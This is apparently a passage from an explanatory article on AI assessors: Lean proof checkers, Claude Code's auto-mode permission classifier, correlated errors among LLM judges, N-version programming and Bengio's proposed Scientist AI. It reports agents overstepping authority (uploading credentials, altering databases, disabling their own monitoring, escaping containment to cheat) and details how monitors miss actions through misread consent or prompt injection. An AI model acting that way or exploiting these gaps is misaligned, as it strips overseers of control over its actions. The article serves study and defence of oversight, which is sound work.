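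The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker, because the version used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies, in effect, that the false proof needed two different bugs at once and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

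Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote both under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program, so the developers also offer a version in another programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

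### Using Lean to train a verifier

Training on Lean's verdicts can also teach a language model to judge proofs in ordinary language. For *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof twice, as a sentence and as Lean code. The models did not see Lean's output, so they could not repair their mistakes. Steps before the first one that failed in Lean were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. A second model call filtered out cases where only the code was wrong. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human annotation.

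A small model, Qwen3-4B, judged every step correctly in 48.2% of test proofs before training on these labels and in 74.7% afterwards. The same amount of training on human labels from another dataset raised the share to 60.3%. The test labels came from the same Lean procedure, which favours the model trained on Lean labels, but that model also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. On one of these, which uses olympiad proofs, the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect proofs was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% after training on human labels. Four commercial models scored between 80.7% and 85.4% without this training.

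Lean's rejections are less reliable as labels than its approvals, because a sound step can fail if it is translated into code incorrectly. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the least reliable kinds of failure, but Claude still judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound in the two largest categories they kept.

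## Claude Code's separate check on an agent's actions

Lean's kernel can check a proof against the fixed rules of logic, but no such rules determine whether a user would have wanted an agent to run a particular command, so coding tools usually ask the user for approval. Claude Code originally did this by default before it ran a command or changed a file. But Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and people who see many harmless requests may stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

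Users who wanted fewer interruptions could run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They could also turn off permission requests altogether, which risked the kind of incidents Anthropic had logged internally. Agents had uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database.

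In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a compromise in which a language model classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic still advised users to run the agent in an isolated environment.

### From a command to a verdict

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. **No change possible, or already allowed.** Reading and searching files needs no check. Neither does anything that the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because the most damaging commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.
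2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run unchecked, which saves time. Users can review them afterwards with version control, which records the history of the files.
3. **Everything else.** The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project, and the delegation of work to other agents.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the classifier receives the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the system seldom needs the reasoning stage.

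More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, disabling security logs, or changing other people's resources. The classifier then checks for exceptions and user consent. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it, so "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

After a refusal, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than the end of the session. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code asks the user. In the original version, it ended the run if no user was present.

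### An assessor without the agent's explanations

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of the commands, including the contents of files and web pages.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete a database might have written that the user implicitly approved this earlier. A classifier that read this claim might accept it. Without the claim, the classifier has to look for the approval in the user's own messages.

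Command results also carry the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read. These instructions may mislead the agent, but they cannot reach the classifier directly. A separate probe also scans command results and warns the agent if the content looks suspicious.

The classifier and the agent therefore differ more in their information and authority than in their weights. The classifier initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as the agent, so both could share blind spots. But the classifier judges each command in a separate call, which should avoid self-attribution bias.

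Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs on a collection of dangerous actions from real sessions. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the results of commands, it performed worse. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When the classifier received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly asked for. Anthropic gives no error rates for these variants. It also added the messages and results at the same time, so the test does not show which of them made the classifier worse.

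Under this design, the classifier often cannot tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, it may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the command looks the same either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design protects better against prompt injection.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions. In "overeager" actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find.

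| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also makes the classifier miss more dangerous actions. The fast filter missed 18 of the synthetic leaks, and the full system missed 57.

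Even a low false-positive rate can produce many refusals over a long session. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a refusal if each had 26 harmless actions and the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

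The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from real mistakes, but it is also the least certain. It represents about 9 of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

That interval accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set contains no dangerous actions that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and to compare the inputs, so the final design may work better on them than on new cases.

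In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project), and the agent tried a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history on the server. The classifier treated the request as consent, even though the user hadn't mentioned a force-push. In other cases, the classifier treated a user's one-time approval of a similar action as consent.

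This weakness is hard to remove because the classifier misreads phrases in the user's messages as permission, but it also needs those messages to recognize real consent. Without them, it blocks legitimate work. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

### Tests by outside researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the job list also contains similar jobs that the request does not cover. For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which targets the agent was allowed to touch. A language model judged every action against those permitted targets, and a human agreed with its judgment in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

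Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the agent, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 (81.0%), including 51 edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The classifier checked the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also checked 69 authorised actions and blocked 22 (31.9%). The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

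Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. But the results fit Anthropic's own account of the misses. Anthropic gives cancelling a similarly named job as an example of what auto mode should block, yet 17 of 32 unauthorised actions went through in the job-cancelling tasks. To catch them, the classifier would have needed information about which jobs the request covered. The agent's lookups might have provided it, but Claude Code removes those results.

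A command's effects may also be hard to predict from its text. A command to clean up a project's build files runs whatever the project's configuration specifies. In one project that removes temporary files, and in another it could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed, and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the previous state.

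Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that damaged a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and the share of harmless versions blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Both systems used an OpenAI model as the assessor, so the 62.7% does not measure Anthropic's own classifier. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

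Wu and colleagues also varied what the assessor received, outside Claude Code:

| Information given to the assessor | Tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command, full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Command, full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

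Observed effects helped the assessor tell the dangerous tasks from their twins, whereas the conversation only made it more suspicious. When the assessor already had the observed effects, adding the conversation led to slightly more harm. This is in the same direction as Anthropic's comparison, although the gap is only about seven tasks. The assessor didn't need the user's request here because the damage was always unwanted, but in ordinary work the user may have asked for a file to be deleted.

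This suggests that an assessor needs its own evidence more than the actor's account. Running a command in advance has limits, though. Caper blocks the sandbox's network access because it could not undo an upload or a sent message. A tool may also behave differently when it runs again.

### The classifier against human reviewers

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement over no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully. Few users seem to review that carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

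A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's decision. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published counts imply the following table:

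| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have raised the figure only to 89.6%, because the testers caught very few of the commands that auto mode missed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, but part of it could be because testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

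Chance or small flaws are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even so, the study favours auto mode in several ways. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and had not come from the agent's work on the task, so they tested whether a reviewer notices danger, which the classifier does well, and not whether it can judge how far the user's consent extends, which it does badly.

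The article also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught every dangerous command. It doesn't state how many different commands the testers saw, either. If there were only a few, the 89% rests on much less evidence than 1,053 cases suggest.

Anthropic commissioned the study, reported the results and sells the product, so the comparison with human reviewers needs more independent confirmation. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection tests in the same article.

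Data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

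### Changes since March

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and later versions extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 unless the user or provider selects another model.

Anthropic has also restored some of the missing information to the classifier without relying on the agent for it. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks which files have changed and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. The classifier receives the project's file of standing instructions as well.

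Some of these additions followed a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context about its surroundings. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%.

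Other changes address the misreading of consent. To lift a block, a user must now name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers only one action. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, remain blocked in auto mode even if the user agrees. These rules correspond to the errors Anthropic found in March, but the documentation gives no new error rate for overeager actions.

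Claude Code no longer ends an unattended run when the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent. The blocked actions still do not go ahead, but the agent can try other approaches, so it has more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If four dangerous attempts each had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 53%.

### Keeping the assessor out of the agent's reach

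An assessor that can block an agent's actions offers little protection if the agent can switch it off or alter its input. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI reported in October, in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to suppress security alerts and remove a monitor.

In auto mode, the classifier by default blocks the agent's attempts to change its own permissions, rewrite its session records, operate Claude Code's interface, or start another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. A settings file inside the project cannot turn on the mode that skips all checks. If the server that reviews an action returns no decision, Claude Code refuses the action.

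However, the classifier enforces many of these rules, so its protection partly depends on its own judgement. User-set rules that forbid particular commands are firmer, because Claude Code applies them in every mode without using a model. The classifier also rereads the user's instructions from the conversation each time, so an instruction such as "don't push" can be lost if Claude Code later shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

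Besides protection from tampering, auto mode falls short of two other traditional requirements for a security gate. Some actions never pass through its classifier, and the classifier is a language model, which is far too large for anyone to analyse completely. Willison objects that protections of this kind are non-deterministic, and prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

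A sandbox can work together with the classifier: the sandbox limits what any command can reach, and the classifier assesses whether the user would want a command that stays within those limits. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it changes critical systems. An engineer at Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode and verifies each step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

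## When the actor and the assessor make the same mistakes

Engineers paired complex components with simple safeguards long before coding agents ran in sandboxes. In some aircraft, the flight guidance system is too complex for the highest level of safety certification, so it steers only by sending commands to an autopilot that has this certification. A simple assessor like this is useful because it does not depend on the actor being right. A second language model, however, may have learned the same misconceptions as the actor, and then it will approve the wrong answers it is most needed to stop.

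### Limiting a complex component with a simple one

Engineers call this pattern *doer/checker*. The doer plans an action, and the checker allows it only if it stays within fixed limits. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001, adds a fallback. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, reliable one takes over if a safety check fails. According to Crenshaw (2008), the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the high-performance one.

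Suppose a program sorts long lists with a fast method so intricate that nobody is sure it is free of bugs. A short checker can go through the result once to see that every number is at least as large as the one before, and confirm that no number has been lost or added. If the check fails, the program sorts the original list again with a slow method that fits in a few lines. The output is therefore correct even if the fast method has bugs.

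Engineers can test a small, simple assessor very thoroughly, or even prove it correct. A proof covers every input, so they don't need to know which mistakes the actor makes or hope that the assessor makes different ones. Lean's kernel is an assessor of this kind. If the assessor is as complex as the actor, engineers have only an error rate from a test, which may not hold for the actor's next mistake.

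In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's paper, Foo says that the key to reliability is a simple and reliable core component, not the degree of diversity. Splitting the same development effort among several versions can even make a system less reliable, depending on how the versions work together.

A simple checker works only when a simple rule defines what counts as correct. A few lines of code can check whether a list is in order, but not whether a diagnosis is right or whether a user wanted a branch deleted. For such questions, designers usually have to add another complex component and hope that it fails in different cases from the first.

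### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the system runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. The method relies on the versions making different mistakes. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the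 tests would not filter out the same faults from every version.

Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their 241 output values with those of a carefully tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

From each version's failure rate, they calculated the chance $P_0$ that no version fails on a given input and the chance $P_1$ that exactly one does, assuming independence. The chance of two or more failures is then $P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1$. If *K* is the number of inputs on which at least two versions actually failed, out of *n* inputs, the test statistic is

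$$z=\frac{K-nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}.$$

If the versions failed independently, there would be about 126 such inputs, but there were 1,255. This gives a *z* of 100.51, well above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Common faults appeared in versions from both universities, so the students had made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered the case where the angle between them is 0° but forgot 180°.

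Two versions of a system can fail on the same input without making the same mistake, because some inputs are harder for both. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

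### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They said the programmers were students working without a strict development process, the program was small, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said their own experiments had produced far fewer shared faults.

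In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, and that the UCLA experiments had also used students and small programs. More importantly, the UCLA team had counted identical faults in the code and had not tested statistically whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Researchers in a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, including John Kelly, one of the critics, ran this test and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

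The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. They never claimed that N-version programming was useless. In their own data, groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. This is a large improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million, given the individual failure rates.

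Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

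Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program caused more than half of all failures, while the other 47 failed only about 173 times on average, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program.

The gain was also limited on shorter tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the solutions, the share was below 30%.

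### Adding a second assessor

The same arithmetic applies to assessors. In the medical example, the actor gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and the assessor passes 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Suppose the developer adds a second assessor with the same error rates and releases only the answers that both pass.

If the two assessors miss wrong answers independently, 30% of 30%, or 9%, get through. If they always miss the same ones, 30% still get through and the added assessor is worthless. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. With miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the share that both let through is

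$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

which here equals 9% plus 21% times ρ. The table assumes that the assessors' false alarms have the same correlation as their misses:

| Correlation | Wrong answers released | Right answers released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 18 | 722 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 741 | 5.0% |
| 1 (identical) | 60 | 760 | 7.3% |

If the two assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% of wrong answers pass both, more than twice the share that would pass if the assessors were independent. The added assessor catches 70% of all wrong answers, but only 35% of those the original assessor missed. Independent assessors also block more right answers than correlated ones do, because their false alarms overlap less.

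An assessor's miss rate depends on whose mistakes the assessor is judging. A rate measured on other models' mistakes may understate how often the assessor misses the mistakes of an actor that shares its misconceptions.

### Shared errors between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. It used the published answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. Every HELM question has three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33% agreement, but the average was 60%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

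Suppose a judge assesses an actor's answers to four-option multiple-choice questions by solving each question itself and comparing answers. Of the questions the actor gets wrong, the judge also gets half wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of these shared errors, the judge passes 30% of the actor's wrong answers. If they chose their wrong answers at random, it would pass only about 17%.

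Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When models were used as judges, each one overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it counted shared mistakes as correct. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

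Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.42. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to every option, so two nearly undecided models count as similar even if their top choices differ.

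Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy, so using a different model as the judge is not enough to avoid self-preference. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% against 41%.

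They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. If this trend continues, stronger assessors will make fewer mistakes, but the actor will also make a larger share of those mistakes.

Some of this agreement may not reflect shared misconceptions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be counted as making the same error. This would happen more often with stronger models. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of the trend, but that does not rule out mistakes in the key. Multiple-choice questions also differ from the long answers and actions that assessors often judge.

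Results from 2026 mostly point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes contained about as much information as

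$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx 2.2$$

independent ones. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel on one dataset and clearly better on two others. However, the best judge was not the same model every time, and a developer can identify it only with labelled data. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

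A different kind of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a dedicated decision model. Possible reasons include every judge reading too literally and the human raters following unstated conventions.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) presents evidence of more diverse errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether agents' work met given requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as mandatory. But low overlap alone does not show that errors are independent. If two verifiers each erred independently on 20% of cases, both would err on 4% and at least one would err on 36%, so they would share only 11% of their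 combined errors.

### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to have a model from another developer check the answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and measured how much more accurate the answers accepted by a verifier were than all answers. In the medical example, this gain is 12.7 percentage points, from 80% to 92.7%. The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the tasks were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. For strong models, checking other families may work better partly because those families include weaker models, which leave more errors to find.

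Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they had pairs of models judge the same claims. They used 15 open-weight models and read each model's judgement with a probe on its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. In the medical example, the same drop in correlation would mean that 29 wrong answers were released instead of 33.

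The assessor's accuracy often matters more than how independent its mistakes are. Suppose a developer can add either an assessor that misses 30% of wrong answers and whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.36 with the actor's, or a weaker one that misses 50% with a correlation of only 0.1. The weaker assessor's mistakes are much more independent, but it lets 35 wrong answers through, compared with 33 for the better one. In Song's small experiment with planted errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from another developer, did no better overall than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

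Replacing a model's written verdict with a probe helps for a similar reason. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, using probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

New information can help even an assessor that has the same weights as the actor. For instance, Caper's record of what a command changed can reveal damage that neither model would have predicted from the command. But information from a shared source does not help if the source is wrong. If the actor and the assessor use the same outdated dosage table, they will agree on the wrong dose.

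People who write tests can make the same mistakes as the programmers. Knight and Leveson's reply cites a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Similarly, if a coding agent misunderstands a request and writes the tests for its own code, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and every test will pass.

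Fixed rules avoid the problem of misread consent, but a rule against every force-push also blocks the ones a user wants, and it does not protect against dangers its author did not foresee.

Developers can measure what a second assessor adds by running it on the wrong answers that the existing one has passed. Its catch rate on those answers is more informative than its overall accuracy or who developed it. This works for common errors but not for very rare ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require. They also find the other arguments for this assumption too weak.

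Without labelled answers, developers can still detect some shared errors by asking models separately about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, both are wrong about one of the claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

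## Scientist AI: a proposed assessor without goals

Two models that share a misconception make the same mistake by accident. An assessor with goals of its own could also approve a harmful action because the action serves those goals. Tests would not expose this if the assessor behaved well whenever it was being tested. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, therefore propose an assessor that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, which they call Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

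### Why the assessor's aims matter

Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two common training methods. Models learn to imitate human writing, including that of people who lie to get what they want. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results or for answers that people like. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. A monitor with such a goal might understate the risk of an action that keeps it running, and one that had only learned to please users might do the same for whatever they wanted to do.

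In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio pointed to recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to evade detection. The incidents involved agents rather than assessors, so they do not show how often a monitor would mislead its operators. AI control researchers, who look for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems have harmful goals, face the same choice between a weaker monitor they trust and a stronger one they do not.

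### A world model and an inference machine

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, limit its actions to giving probabilities, and have no goals.

The *world model* produces theories of cause and effect that could explain the data and gives each a *posterior* probability. This is proportional to the theory's *prior* probability, assigned before seeing any data, multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory is true. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival has 1/1,024 of the rival's prior, so the data must be 1,024 times as probable under the longer theory for the two to have equal posteriors.

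The *inference machine* is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Ideally, this probability is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page of code, and the inference machine to the large network needed to play well. A network can learn Go from games generated with the rules, and the inference machine could similarly learn from examples generated by the world model.

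The system also has to distinguish facts from claims. If a website says that a pill is harmless, the data record only that the website said so. The pill may be harmless, or the seller may have said so to make money.

Scientist AI would guard an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. This resembles Chow's rule, with harm in place of error. The assessor would have its own weights and training objective, and the power to block. This is the long-term plan, which requires training a new system from scratch. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model, which could keep its misconceptions and any goals it has.

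### Why an average may not be cautious enough

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the competing theories to a committee of wise people. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is outvoted, the committee may approve a harmful action. Following the most pessimistic member would avoid this, but in a large enough committee, one member will nearly always predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose following the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

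Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder, and three theories fit what it has seen so far:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder contains only temporary files | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| It contains the only copy of some reports | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| A running database uses it | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

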